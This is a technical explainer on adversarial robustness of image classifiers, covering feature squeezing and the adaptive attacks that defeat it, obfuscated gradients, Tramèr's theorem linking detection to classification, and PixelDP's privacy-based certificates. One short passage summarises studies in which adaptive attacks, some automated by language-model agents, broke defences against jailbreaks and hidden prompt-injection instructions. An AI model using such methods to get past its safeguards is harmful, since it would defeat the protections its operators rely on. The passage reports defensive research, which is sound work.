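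The success rates on both sides are also flawed because the attacker could change any pixel by any amount. Such an attacker can replace a picture of a 4 with a picture of a 9, which the model will classify as a 9 before and after squeezing, so a perfect attack would always succeed. Xu and colleagues acknowledged that these rates don't measure robustness. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, go further and treat a success rate below 100% with no limit on changes as a sign that the attack is searching badly. On that reading, the fall to 68% shows that this search had become less effective, but gives little information about how many adversarial examples remained.

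### Does the clipping test settle it?

Xu and colleagues clipped the finished perturbations so that no pixel changed by more than 0.3, a common limit for MNIST. This reduced the attack's success rate to 1% when any wrong label counted as a success, and to 0% for both targets.

An attacker who knew about the limit would search within it from the start, and clipping a finished perturbation is a poor substitute for that. The attack had been free to make large changes, and the largest change to any pixel in its successful examples averaged between 0.79 and 0.89. If it raised a black pixel to 0.79, the pixel would become white in the 1-bit copy. Clipping would lower the pixel to 0.3, which rounds to black, so the change would disappear from the copy.

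Even so, the 1% may be close to correct for MNIST, because such an attacker can do little to alter the 1-bit copy of a digit. A change of 0.3 flips very few of its pixels, so the model usually still classifies the copy correctly. If the attacker fools the model on the full picture, the two outputs disagree and the score is high.

Research on other defences supports this. According to *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), an adversarially trained MNIST network learned to do something similar by itself. Its first layer made three copies of the image, each cut off at a different brightness. Schott, Rauber and colleagues found in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (2018) that adversarial training did not do much better on MNIST than turning each pixel black or white.

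This protection depends on the dataset, though. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) tested fixed cutoff filters in the first layer of a network. The filters greatly reduced the number of training images that a robust MNIST model needed, but the paper's theory and experiments indicate that they mainly help when the pixels are already close to black or white, unlike those in colour photographs, which have values across the whole range.

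The limit of 0.3 also covers only attacks measured in L-infinity. An attacker who turns a few dozen pixels from black to white exceeds that limit, but makes only a small change in L0. Rounding every pixel to black or white can also remove too much. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) presents pairs of digits that people label differently but that become identical after this rounding. A model that receives only the rounded version gives both the same label with high confidence.

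### Adding randomness

Xu and colleagues also proposed making the squeezers unpredictable, since the attacker's search depends on knowing exactly what they do. Instead of fixing the 1-bit filter's cutoff at 0.5, they drew it from a normal distribution with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.0625. They then tried an attack that anticipated this by searching for pictures that worked at all three cutoffs of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. None of these attacks limited the size of the change.

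| Success on MNIST | Any wrong label | Next label | Least likely label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cutoff | 68% | 44% | 24% |
| Random cutoff, same attack | 17.0% | 16.2% | 7.6% |
| Random cutoff, attack on three cutoffs | 46.5% | 34.5% | 28.5% |

Most of the protection disappeared once the attack accounted for the randomness. For the least likely label, the attack did at least as well as against the fixed cutoff. About 89% of the random cutoffs fall between 0.4 and 0.6, so three values already cover most of the cutoffs the detector might use, and an attacker could add more.

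The attacker did have to make larger changes. The average L2 size of successful examples rose from 2.80 to 3.63 for any wrong label, and by similar proportions for the two targets. Xu and colleagues described many of the resulting images as unrecognisable or suspicious-looking. The detector is meant for systems in which nobody checks the images, so their appearance doesn't help the defence.

### Stronger versions of ordinary attacks

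Sharma and Chen (2018), in *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, next tested the defence with stronger versions of non-adaptive attacks, which ignore the detector. They used the same trained models, squeezers and thresholds as Xu and colleagues' final MNIST and CIFAR-10 detectors, so this time the defence was not an outdated version.

The main setting they changed was κ, the confidence parameter of the Carlini and Wagner (CW) attack. Before a model computes probabilities, it gives each label a raw score, Z. The attack keeps pushing until the wrong label t leads every other label by at least κ:

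Z_t − max Z_j ≥ κ, over all j ≠ t

The ratio between two labels' probabilities is e raised to the difference in their raw scores. At κ = 10, the value Xu and colleagues had used, the wrong label is about 22,000 times as probable as the runner-up. Raising κ further hardly changes these probabilities, but it moves the adversarial picture farther from the boundary between the labels, so squeezing is less likely to restore the right label.

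Sharma and Chen also tested EAD, a variant of the CW attack that adds a penalty on the L1 size of the perturbation and so tends to concentrate the change in fewer pixels. These are the results against the CIFAR-10 detector when any wrong label would do:

| κ | CW success | CW L2 | CW L-infinity | EAD success | EAD L2 | EAD L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32% | 0.274 | 0.033 | 46% | 0.379 | 0.079 |
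| 30 | 78% | 0.712 | 0.073 | 78% | 0.876 | 0.146 |
| 50 | 96% | 1.416 | 0.130 | 94% | 1.550 | 0.206 |
| 70 | 100% | 2.827 | 0.243 | 100% | 2.670 | 0.317 |

Even the first row is worse for the detector than the original tests suggested. Xu and colleagues had tried the CW attacks only with a particular target label. Sharma and Chen's targeted CW attack at κ = 10 also never evaded the detector, but their untargeted version, with the other settings unchanged, succeeded on 32% of the images.

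Sharma and Chen describe the stronger examples as having minimal visual distortion, but they judged this by eye. At κ = 50, the CW attack's largest change averaged 0.130, or about 33 levels, four times the usual CIFAR-10 limit of 8 levels. The iterated fast gradient attack (BIM) fooled the model and passed the detector on every image with an average largest change of 0.070, or about 18 levels. These results alone don't show whether the detector fails within the usual limit. In later tests by Aldahdooh and colleagues, it did, catching under 9% of BIM's examples at 8 levels.

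On MNIST, EAD got 80% of the pictures past the detector at κ = 20, with an average L2 size of 2.77. The adaptive attack in the authors' reply got 68% past the same detector, with an average of 2.80. The difference is larger for the least likely label, where EAD reached 78% with an average of 4.12, compared with 24% and 4.67 for the adaptive attack. The two tests used different samples of 100 digits, but EAD did better even though it ignored the detector and the adaptive attack was built to evade it. The adaptive attack was therefore probably much weaker than the strongest available.

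These MNIST results are still consistent with some protection at the limit of 0.3. EAD's largest change to a pixel averaged at least 0.88, and BIM reached 100% success only with changes of 0.9, which visibly damaged the digits.

### Why rounding and noise slow an attack down without stopping it

Rounding to 4 bits turns a pixel value of 108 into 102, and the result is the same if the attacker raises the pixel to 109 or 110. Such small changes don't affect the model's error, so the gradient is zero and an ordinary attack doesn't change the pixel. But at 111 the rounded value jumps to 119. Adversarial examples therefore still exist, and rounding only stops the usual attack from finding them.

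Athalye and colleagues call this effect obfuscated gradients and give a simple way round it. Rounding returns roughly the same picture that it received, so the attacker can run the model with rounding in place and then ignore the rounding when computing the gradient:

∇ₓJ(q(x)) ≈ ∇J(z), at z = q(x)

The attacker computes the gradient of the error on the correct label at the rounded picture and applies it to the original one. If the gradient points upwards for the pixel at 108, the attacker keeps raising that pixel until it crosses the rounding boundary. Each step is slightly wrong, so the attack takes more steps, but these inaccuracies matter little over many steps.

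An attacker facing a random defence averages the gradient over many draws of the noise, as Lecuyer and colleagues did when they attacked their own model. This works because the gradient of an average equals the average of the gradients. Xu and colleagues applied the same idea on a smaller scale in their attack on three cutoffs.

Athalye and colleagues tested both methods on nine defences that the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations had accepted. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the new attacks broke six of those completely and one partially. Three cases are close to the squeezers:

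- Chuan Guo and colleagues had put simple operations, including rounding and JPEG compression, in front of an ImageNet classifier. With their strongest operations, the classifier had kept over 60% accuracy under attack. Athalye and colleagues got round each operation separately and brought the accuracy of the strongest defence down to 0%, while reaching the label they wanted every time.
- Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a string of ones and zeros, which also breaks the gradient. Its inventors' own attack left a CIFAR-10 model with 50% accuracy at a limit of 8 levels. The new attack left it with 0%.
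- Cihang Xie and colleagues had resized and padded each picture at random, and had dismissed a stronger attack over many random choices as computationally impossible. Averaging the gradient took the accuracy from 32.8% to 0%, even though Athalye and colleagues only counted an attack as successful if it worked in ten runs out of ten.

Adversarial training was one of the two defences that did not depend on the effect. It kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8 levels.

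None of the nine defences was feature squeezing, and the comparison isn't exact. An attack on Guo and colleagues' defence only had to make the model misread the transformed picture, while an attack on feature squeezing must also make the model's outputs for the original and squeezed pictures agree. But an attacker can add the detection score to the quantity that the search minimises. He and colleagues had to leave rounding out of the gradient and hope that a suitable picture turned up. An attacker can instead apply the rounding when running the model and ignore it only when computing the gradient, which gives the search a direction.

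### What does squeezing still give a defender?

Squeezing makes an attack slower and forces somewhat larger changes. Xu and colleagues found that the adaptive attack took about 20 seconds per digit, around 60 times as long as the ordinary CW attack, and He and colleagues needed up to three minutes per example. Athalye and colleagues argue that extra computing time shouldn't count as robustness, since an attacker can wait. The delay could hinder an attacker who needs many adversarial examples or needs them quickly, but it won't protect a target that is worth a few minutes of effort.

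The larger changes matter more for digits than for photographs. On CIFAR-10, the combined detector raised the average L2 size from 0.214 to 0.601. If the attacker spreads the change evenly, that is an increase from about 1 level to 3, and a person is unlikely to notice either. The case for squeezing is strongest for 1-bit rounding on nearly black-and-white pictures when the attacker can change each pixel only by a limited amount. The same reasoning might apply to scanned text, though these studies only tested digits.

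Squeezing also catches attackers who make the smallest change that works, as Xu and colleagues remarked of the CW attacks in their earlier note. The detector can therefore serve as an extra check that takes little compute and can stop someone who runs a published attack with its default settings. An attacker can evade it by raising κ, even without knowing that the detector exists.

### How do researchers test defences now?

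Athalye and colleagues set out a standard in 2018 that still describes a convincing test. The defender fixes every detail of the defence and states which changes the attacker may make to an input. Someone then designs an attack against that exact defence, restricted only by those limits. If the defender changes anything afterwards, the attack has to be redesigned.

They also recommend scoring each image by the best attack on it. Suppose one attack succeeds on the first 50 of 100 images and a second attack succeeds on the other 50. Each has a success rate of 50%, but an attacker who can try both will succeed on every image. The original feature-squeezing tests give separate detection rates for eleven attacks. These rates can't show how often an attacker who tries all eleven would succeed, because they don't indicate which images each attack got through on.

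Much recent work applies the same principle to language models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) used several kinds of adaptive attack, including attacks by people, to break 12 well-known defences fully or substantially. They were meant to stop people from talking a model out of its safety rules or hiding instructions in text that the model reads. According to the paper, such defences are tested less well than image defences were a decade earlier, because most researchers no longer try strong adaptive attacks.

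Designing a new attack for every defence takes expert time, so some researchers are trying to automate it. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models can break published defences against adversarial examples without human help. The strongest combination of agents broke 87% of the defences that resembled homework exercises, but only 37% of the real ones. The published logs, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, cover models such as GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Much stronger models have appeared since, so an automated attacker could probably break more than 37% of the real defences today.

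*AutoDojo* (2026) automates adaptive attacks on AI agents that read untrusted text. It uses a language model to improve each hidden instruction within a small number of queries. Some defences still protected the agents, especially those that rely on the design of the whole system.

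## Is detecting an adversarial input easier than classifying it correctly?

Detection looks easier than correct classification, because a detector can refuse to answer without working out the correct label. In *Playing it Safe*, Laidlaw (2019) points out that refusing is also less harmful than a wrong answer in many safety-critical applications.

Detectors haven't fulfilled the hope that detection would be easier than classification. Aldahdooh and colleagues recount that Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors and broke them all by changing the attack's objective. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022) gives a general reason to doubt detectors. A detector that withstands every attack of size r can be turned into a classifier that withstands every attack of size r/2. This classifier would usually be far too slow to run, but the conversion means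 that a claim of robust detection is also a claim that robust classification is possible.

### The theorem and its proof

Let f be a classifier that can also reject an input. For a test input x with the correct label y, f succeeds at attack size r if

f(x) = y, and f(x′) is either y or "reject" for every x′ within distance r of x

The robust accuracy with detection of f is the share of test inputs on which f succeeds. Rejecting an unaltered picture counts as a failure, so a detector that rejects everything scores 0. For a classifier g that never rejects, robust accuracy at size r is the share of test inputs x where g(x′) = y for every x′ within r of x.

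By the theorem, if f's robust accuracy with detection is A at size r, then one can use f to build a classifier g whose robust accuracy is at least A at size r/2. This holds for any distance that obeys the triangle inequality (a detour through a third point is never shorter than the direct route), including L0, L1, L2 and L-infinity.

Given an input z, the classifier g searches everything within r/2 of z for an input that f doesn't reject, and returns f's label for it. If there is none, g returns any label. To see why this works, take a test input x on which f succeeds, and suppose an attacker moves x to a point z at most r/2 away.

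1. The search always finds something, because x itself lies within r/2 of z and f accepts x.
2. Suppose the search finds w. It lies within r/2 of z, and z lies within r/2 of x, so w is within r of x.
3. Since f succeeds on x, it gives every input within r of x either the label y or a rejection. It didn't reject w, so it labels w as y.
4. The classifier g therefore returns y, the correct label.

The search doesn't have to recover the original picture, since any accepted input in the ball gives the right answer.

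The search makes g impractical. On CIFAR-10 with r = 8/255, it covers every picture within 4 levels of z. Each of the 3,072 values can take up to nine levels, so the number of candidates has more than 2,900 digits. A gradient-based search would be faster, but it could miss an accepted picture, and the proof requires the search to find one whenever one exists. The construction needs no extra training data because it uses the finished detector unchanged.

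### Why the radius halves

Suppose each input is a single number, with cats at 0 and dogs at 10. A detector labels anything up to 1 as a cat and anything 9 or above as a dog, and rejects anything in between. It withstands attacks of size 8 because it still rejects a cat moved to 8.

The classifier built from the detector searches 4 units on either side of its input. If the attacker moves a cat to 4, the search covers 0 to 8, and the only accepted inputs in that range are cats. If the attacker moves it to 6 instead, the search covers 2 to 10 and finds only dogs. Searching farther wouldn't help, since a search of 8 units around 4 would find both labels.

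No other classifier could do much better, because an attacker who can move inputs by a distance of 5 can bring an image of a cat and an image of a dog to the same point. A classifier has to give that point one label, but a detector can reject it.

Error-correcting codes have the same factor of two, and Tramèr describes the construction as a form of minimum distance decoding. A receiver who knows that every message is either 000 or 111 can detect up to two flipped bits but correct only one.

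Tramèr also proved the converse for distances like these, where two inputs have a midpoint. Given a classifier g that is robust at r/2, the detector accepts an input only if g gives the same label to everything within r/2 of it. An unaltered picture passes this test if g is robust on it. If an attacker moves that picture by up to r, the midpoint of the move is within r/2 of both ends, so g still labels the midpoint correctly. Either g also labels the altered picture correctly, or g gives it a different label from the midpoint and the detector rejects it. In the cat and dog example, a classifier with its cutoff at 5 and a half-radius of 4 gives back the original detector, which rejects everything between 1 and 9.

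Laidlaw had already tried a similar practical method, an adversarially trained classifier that abstains near the boundary between labels. Training the classifier and its abstention region together improved accuracy and robustness.

Results for certified defences closely match the factor of two. Tramèr compared a classifier by Huan Zhang and colleagues, which had 39% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an L-infinity perturbation size of 4/255, with a detector by Fatemeh Sheikholeslami and colleagues, which had 37% at 8/255. At double those sizes, the classifier had 33% and the detector 32%. This agreement is suggestive, but the theorem means less for certificates, because an unlimited search could certify any robust classifier by checking every input in the perturbation ball. It would therefore not be surprising if a slow classifier had a better certificate.

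### Checking the claims of published detectors

The theorem gives researchers a way to check a detector without attacking it. They work out the robust accuracy that the detector's results imply, and compare it with the best classifier at half the attack size. Most papers on detectors don't report robust accuracy with detection, so Tramèr estimated it from other figures:

robust accuracy with detection ≥ 1 − model's error rate − false positive rate − share of attacks missed

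This estimate is cautious because it can count the same picture more than once. It also treats the paper's attacks as if they were the worst possible, as Tramèr did when interpreting the detectors' claims.

Of 14 published detectors, 12 had results that implied a classifier more robust than the best one Tramèr used for comparison. In the 2021 workshop version, Tramèr counted 10 of 13. One detector, from David Miller and colleagues, had results that imply 75% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 against perturbations of L2 size 2.9. By the theorem, this implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at size 1.45, where the best existing classifier reached 30%.

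Most of the 12 detectors had been tested only against static attacks, but even an adaptive test can be too weak. Jayaram Raghuram and colleagues tested their detector on MNIST against adaptive attacks with an L2 size of 8.9, and their reported results imply a robust accuracy of at least 74%. That size exceeds the average distance between a digit and the nearest digit of another class. An attacker could therefore often replace a digit with a real one from another class, so the true accuracy must be much lower.

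Tramèr concluded that such a detector is either a major advance in classification or less robust than claimed. A third possibility is that slow classifiers are easier to build than fast ones, but Tramèr doubted this for ordinary images. Adversarial training can reach 100% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10's training pictures, so the difficulty seems to lie in generalising to new pictures. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* proved for an artificial task that robust generalisation takes more data than ordinary generalisation, however much computing power is available. This evidence does not prove that Tramèr was right, but I would not expect a simple statistical test on a network's features to overcome the difficulty.

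### What would feature squeezing's results imply?

Feature squeezing is one of the 12. Tramèr credited it with at least 67% on ImageNet at an L2 size of 1.0, against 54% for a 2019 classifier at 0.5. But the 67% looks too high for a fair comparison. The model that Xu and colleagues used labelled 69.70% of ordinary photographs correctly, and subtracting the false positives alone leaves about 61%. Reaching a figure near 67% requires starting from the model's top-5 accuracy of 88.25%, which counts an answer as correct if the right label has one of the five highest scores. Accuracy figures for robust classifiers normally count only the top label.

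Using top-label accuracy and the overall detection rates from the original tests, the estimate gives:

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's error rate | 0.57% | 5.16% | 30.30% |
| False positive rate | 3.98% | 4.93% | 8.33% |
| Attacks missed | 1.85% | 15.47% | 14.06% |
| Implied robust accuracy with detection | 93.6% | 74.4% | 47.3% |

The detection rates combine attacks in several norms, so they don't correspond to a single attack size. We can generously assume that they hold against every L-infinity attack up to 16/255 on CIFAR-10 and 8/255 on ImageNet. The theorem would then give a slow classifier with 74.4% robust accuracy at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, and one with 47.3% at 4/255 on ImageNet.

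The CIFAR-10 result would have been a breakthrough in 2018, because the adversarially trained model that Athalye and colleagues tested kept only 47% accuracy at that perturbation size, but it would not be one now. Under AutoAttack at the same sizes, the best models in Bunzel's 2026 comparison score 75.28% on CIFAR-10 and 62.12% on ImageNet. Even the average robust model scores 46.69% on ImageNet, about the same as the squeezing figure. The MNIST result would not be a breakthrough either. If the rates held for perturbations up to 0.3, they would imply 93.6% accuracy at 0.15, and the classifier in Tramèr's comparison already kept 94% at 0.25.

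Feature squeezing's claims therefore look modest by current standards, but they didn't hold up against stronger attacks. Tramèr's check can expose a claim that is too good, but a weak detector can pass it. The converse theorem suggests that a robust classifier is a better starting point for a robust detector. If the best CIFAR-10 classifier really has 75.28% robust accuracy at 8/255, it yields a slow detector with the same robust accuracy at 16/255.

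### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem doesn't apply to a detector that only has to stop static attackers. Such a detector may catch nearly every example from a known attack and still accept many other adversarial examples nearby. The classifier g searches through all of those, so it may return the wrong label from one of them.

It doesn't rule out fast detectors either. A fast detector at size r guarantees only a slow classifier at r/2, and there may be no fast one. *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) constructs a task in which a very robust classifier exists but, under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can learn it. The task is artificial and the paper doesn't give a fast detector for it, but the result shows that computing time can matter a great deal. Even without a speed advantage, detection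 could be useful if it works against perturbations twice as large as a classifier can handle.

Palumbo, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Two Heads are Better than One*, used Tramèr's converse to build a defence. The defender sees the whole batch of unlabelled test inputs, including any altered ones, before choosing a model. In their theory, the option to reject triples the attack size that such a defender can tolerate, although the procedure may fail to find a suitable model. Their practical version reached 73.9% on CIFAR-10 at an L-infinity size of 8/255, compared with 66.6% for the best earlier classifier they cited. The best ordinary classifier now scores slightly higher without rejecting anything or seeing the test batch, though the two figures come from different attacks.

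Other attackers fall outside the theorem because their changes have no suitable measure of size. For example, researchers usually measure a sticker by the number of neighbouring pixels it covers, and that measure breaks the triangle inequality. *An Analysis of Robustness of Non-Lipschitz Networks* (2020) gives a case where rejection is essential. Its attacker can change a network's internal features by any amount, but only in randomly chosen directions. The paper proves that a classifier can be robust to this attacker, but only if it is allowed to abstain. Making the classifier stricter also makes it abstain on more natural inputs. *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining* (Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti, 2021) proves a similar trade-off for two-class problems, which holds however the designer chooses when to abstain.

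Detecting an adversarial input can be harder than answering it correctly when a model produces text or other open-ended output instead of a label. Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, explain that when two classifiers disagree, at least one must be wrong because only one label can be correct, whereas two different generated answers may both be valid. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) cites a proof by Gluch and Goldwasser that for some generative tasks, identifying an adversarial input is strictly harder than using extra computation to answer it correctly.

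## How does differential privacy yield a robustness guarantee?

Computer scientists developed the theory of differential privacy for publishing statistics about a database without exposing the people in it. PixelDP uses it to limit how far a small change to an image can move the model's average scores. If the top label's lead is too large for such a change to overturn, PixelDP can certify the prediction.

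The successful attack on random resizing showed that randomness alone provides no such limit. Lecuyer and colleagues argue that earlier randomised defences lacked a theory of how much noise to add and where, and that some added too little. Differential privacy provides a way to calculate how much noise is needed.

### The original privacy guarantee

Suppose a hospital publishes the number of its patients who have a certain disease. Someone who knows the status of every patient but one can work out the last by subtraction. To prevent this, the hospital adds random noise to the count. A published figure of 40.7 could then easily have come from a true count of 40 or 41.

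Differential privacy makes this idea exact. Let A be a randomised algorithm, and let d and d′ be two databases that differ in one record. The algorithm satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

P(A(d) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(A(d′) ∈ S) + δ

The parameter ε limits the ratio between the two probabilities. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, no outcome is more than about 1.105 times as likely under one database as under the other. The parameter δ allows a small departure from that limit. Privacy researchers keep δ extremely small because an algorithm that publishes the whole database with probability δ, and otherwise publishes nothing, satisfies the definition even with ε = 0.

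PixelDP relies on two consequences of the definition, which Fioretto, Van Hentenryck and Ziani (2024) list among its inherent properties in *Differential Privacy*. The first is the post-processing property, which means that any computation on a private output keeps the same guarantee as long as it doesn't use the database again. For example, if a newspaper prints the headline "cases rise" exactly when the hospital's noisy count falls in a certain range, the guarantee still holds for the headline because the definition already covers every range of counts.

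The second is group privacy, which covers databases that differ in several records. We can turn one database into the other by changing one record at a time. With δ = 0, each change multiplies the bound by e^ε, so for k records it becomes e^(kε). A family of five in the hospital's database therefore gets less protection than one patient, but PixelDP can use the same property to extend a guarantee for small attacks to larger ones.

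### Treating an image as a database

Lecuyer and colleagues treat the image as the database and its pixel values as the records. The classifier is the randomised algorithm, and its list of scores is the output. Differential privacy then requires that changing one pixel value hardly changes the distribution of the scores.

Counting changed records corresponds to the L0 norm, which treats a change of one level the same as a change from black to white. That is a poor fit for attacks that change every pixel slightly. Chatzikokolakis, Andrés and colleagues (2013), in *Broadening the scope of differential privacy using metrics*, had already extended the definition to other distances between databases, and PixelDP uses this extension with the norms that measure attacks. The requirement becomes

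P(A(x) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(A(x′) ∈ S) + δ, for all x and x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r

Here x is the original image and x′ is any altered version within distance r of it. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, Zhao (2026) instead puts the distance between the two images in the exponent, so the bound grows with that distance.

Despite its name, PixelDP doesn't protect privacy. Differentially private training limits what a model's parameters reveal about any one training example, whereas PixelDP limits how much a model's scores can change when the picture it is classifying changes. Lecuyer and colleagues point out that neither guarantee implies the other, since their training procedure doesn't hide the training data and a privately trained model can still be easy to fool. PixelDP doesn't hide the picture being classified either, because it uses an average score, which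 isn't random.

Researchers had previously connected differential privacy with robustness to changes in the training data. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) combines the two uses by certifying training and prediction together. It uses a newer definition of differential privacy that replaces the pair (ε, δ) with a curve.

### From probabilities to average scores

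The privacy definition limits probabilities, but PixelDP chooses a label by its average score over the noise. Write A_k(x) for the random score of label k and E[A_k(x)] for its average. The predicted label is the one with the highest average:

f(x) = the label k with the largest E[A_k(x)]

To turn a limit on probabilities into a limit on averages, Lecuyer and colleagues use a standard identity. For any random score A between 0 and 1,

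E[A] = ∫₀¹ P(A > t) dt

Suppose a score is 0.2 half the time and 0.8 the other half. It always exceeds any threshold t below 0.2, and exceeds any threshold between 0.2 and 0.8 half the time. The area under these probabilities, plotted against t, is 0.2 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5, which is the average score.

For each threshold t, "the score exceeds t" is a set of outputs, so the privacy definition applies to it:

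P(A(x) > t) ≤ e^ε · P(A(x′) > t) + δ

Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives

E[A(x)] ≤ e^ε · E[A(x′)] + δ

Lecuyer and colleagues call this the expected output stability bound. It also holds with x and x′ swapped, because the definition covers every pair of images within distance r. If the score could reach 10 instead of 1, the integral would run to 10 and the last term would be 10δ.

The bound requires nonnegative scores. If an algorithm always returned −1, the bound with δ = 0 would become −1 ≤ −e^ε, which is false for any positive ε. An earlier version of the paper wrongly applied the bound to outputs that can be negative. The correction handles the positive and negative parts separately. The error didn't affect the results for classifiers, because their scores lie between 0 and 1.

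### The test for a robust prediction

Suppose label k has the highest average score on the original image x, and let i be any other label. An attacker wants to lower k's score and raise i's. The stability bound limits both changes.

1. Applied to k, it gives E[A_k(x)] ≤ e^ε · E[A_k(x′)] + δ. Rearranged, this says that k's score on the altered image is at least (E[A_k(x)] − δ) / e^ε.
2. Applied to i with the images swapped, it says that i's score on the altered image is at most e^ε · E[A_i(x)] + δ.
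3. The prediction can't change if k's lowest possible score is higher than i's highest possible score:

(E[A_k(x)] − δ) / e^ε > e^ε · E[A_i(x)] + δ

4. Multiplying by e^ε and moving δ to the right gives the robustness condition:

E[A_k(x)] > e^(2ε) · E[A_i(x)] + (1 + e^ε) · δ

If this holds for the runner-up, it holds for every other label, because their scores are no higher. The factor is e^(2ε) because the attacker can lower the top label's score and raise the runner-up's, each by a factor of up to e^ε.

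Suppose the average scores are 0.90 for cat and 0.05 for dog, the runner-up, and the model satisfies the definition at size r with ε = 1 and δ = 0.05. On any altered image within r, the average score for cat is at least (0.90 − 0.05) / 2.718 = 0.31, and the average score for dog is at most 2.718 × 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.19. The cat prediction is therefore certified at r. The calculation needs scores only for the original image.

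The test is cautious, so an input can fail it even when no adversarial example exists. With δ = 0, these scores stop passing at ε = 1.445, where cat's lower limit and dog's upper limit meet at 0.21. But the labels other than cat total only 0.10. Even if that total grew by the full factor of e^1.445, or about 4.24, it would reach only 0.42, leaving cat with at least 0.58. Cullen and colleagues report that later certificates based directly on the attacker's worst case perform better.

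### Why δ is not a failure probability

In data privacy, δ can be the probability of a complete failure, as with an algorithm that publishes the whole database with probability δ. A reader might therefore expect a PixelDP certificate with δ = 0.05 to be wrong 5% of the time.

If the exact average scores are known, a prediction that meets the robustness condition is certain to be robust, whatever the value of δ. This is because the prediction depends on averages of scores between 0 and 1. An event with probability 0.05 can change such an average by at most 0.05, even if it moves the score all the way from 0 to 1. The term (1 + e^ε) · δ in the robustness condition already allows for this worst case on both labels.

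The small chance of error in a real certificate comes from estimating the averages with a finite number of noisy runs. In data privacy, if the hospital published a fresh noisy count every day, anyone could average out the noise, so the ε values of the separate releases add up. PixelDP can run the model hundreds of times without adding up ε values because, as Lecuyer and colleagues explain, the estimate doesn't have to be private. It only has to be close to the true average, and the stability bound already limits how much a small input change can move that average.

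This also means δ can be far larger than privacy researchers would accept. In a robustness certificate, a larger δ only requires the top label to have a larger lead, whereas in the privacy setting a δ of 0.143 would let the hospital publish its whole database about one time in seven.

### How much noise is enough?

An ordinary classifier doesn't satisfy the definition for any useful ε and δ, because it always returns the same scores for the same image and a small change can move them a lot. PixelDP adds random noise at one point in the network. Let g be the part of the network before that point. The noise has to hide the difference between g(x) and g(x′), so the amount needed depends on the sensitivity of g, the most its output can change per unit of change in its input:

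Δ = max ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

The maximum is over all pairs of different images. If the noise goes directly into the image, g leaves the image unchanged and Δ = 1, as long as both distances use the same norm. If a first layer doubled every value, Δ would be 2 and the noise would have to be twice as large.

By the post-processing property, the guarantee holds through the rest of the network, however many layers it has, provided those layers depend on the image only through the noisy values. Because those layers don't need to be analysed, the method could work on networks as large as Inception.

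PixelDP uses two kinds of noise. Laplace noise has a density proportional to e^(−|z|/b), where b is its scale. Suppose a pixel value is 0.50 in the original image and 0.60 in the altered one, and b = 0.1. For any noisy value v, the ratio of its two likelihoods is

e^((|v − 0.60| − |v − 0.50|) / 0.1)

The two distances in the exponent can't differ by more than 0.10, so the ratio is never more than e, which corresponds to ε = 1. With many pixels, the independent noise draws multiply these ratios, so their exponents add up. The total depends on the sum of the absolute changes, which is why Laplace noise suits the L1 norm. In general it gives

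ε = Δ · r / b, with δ = 0

Gaussian noise has thinner tails. The ratio of the two likelihoods keeps growing as the noisy value moves farther out, so no single ε covers every possible output. Values that far out are rare, and δ accounts for them. The standard result is that noise with standard deviation σ gives (ε, δ)-differential privacy if

σ = √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) · Δ · r / ε, for ε ≤ 1

Here Δ measures the change in g's output in the L2 norm. The cap on ε comes from the proof of this formula, not from any property of images.

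In both formulas, doubling the attack size doubles ε if the noise stays the same. This is group privacy again. For Gaussian noise, the formula only works until ε reaches 1. (Lecuyer and colleagues write that ε halves, but their accompanying formula correctly doubles it.) An operator can therefore fix the noise and then find each image's certified radius, which is the largest r at which the robustness condition still holds.

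### A worked example

Take the same average scores, 0.90 and 0.05, and add the noise directly to the image so that Δ = 1. With Laplace noise, δ is 0 and the condition is

0.90 > e^(2ε) · 0.05

This requires e^(2ε) to be below 18, so ε must be below ½ ln 18, or about 1.445. Since r = ε · b, the certified L1 radius is about 1.45b.

With Gaussian noise, the calculation has to choose both ε and δ. For these scores, the best choice is the largest allowed ε, which is 1. The condition then leaves room for

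δ = (0.90 − e² · 0.05) / (1 + e) = 0.531 / 3.718 ≈ 0.143

Putting these values into the noise formula gives

r = σ / √(2 ln(1.25/0.143)) ≈ σ / 2.08 ≈ 0.48σ

The certified L2 radius is therefore about 0.48σ. A smaller δ would leave some of the top label's lead unused and so give a smaller radius. With δ = 0.05, which Lecuyer and colleagues used to set the noise for their networks, the radius would be 0.39σ.

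The same method gives these radii for other scores:

| Top score | Runner-up | L1 radius, Laplace noise | L2 radius, Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.51b | 0.17σ |
| 0.90 | 0.05 | 1.45b | 0.48σ |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 2.30b | 0.55σ |

The Gaussian radius barely grows between the last two rows because ε has already reached its cap. Even with perfect scores of 1 and 0, this formula can't certify more than 0.57σ.

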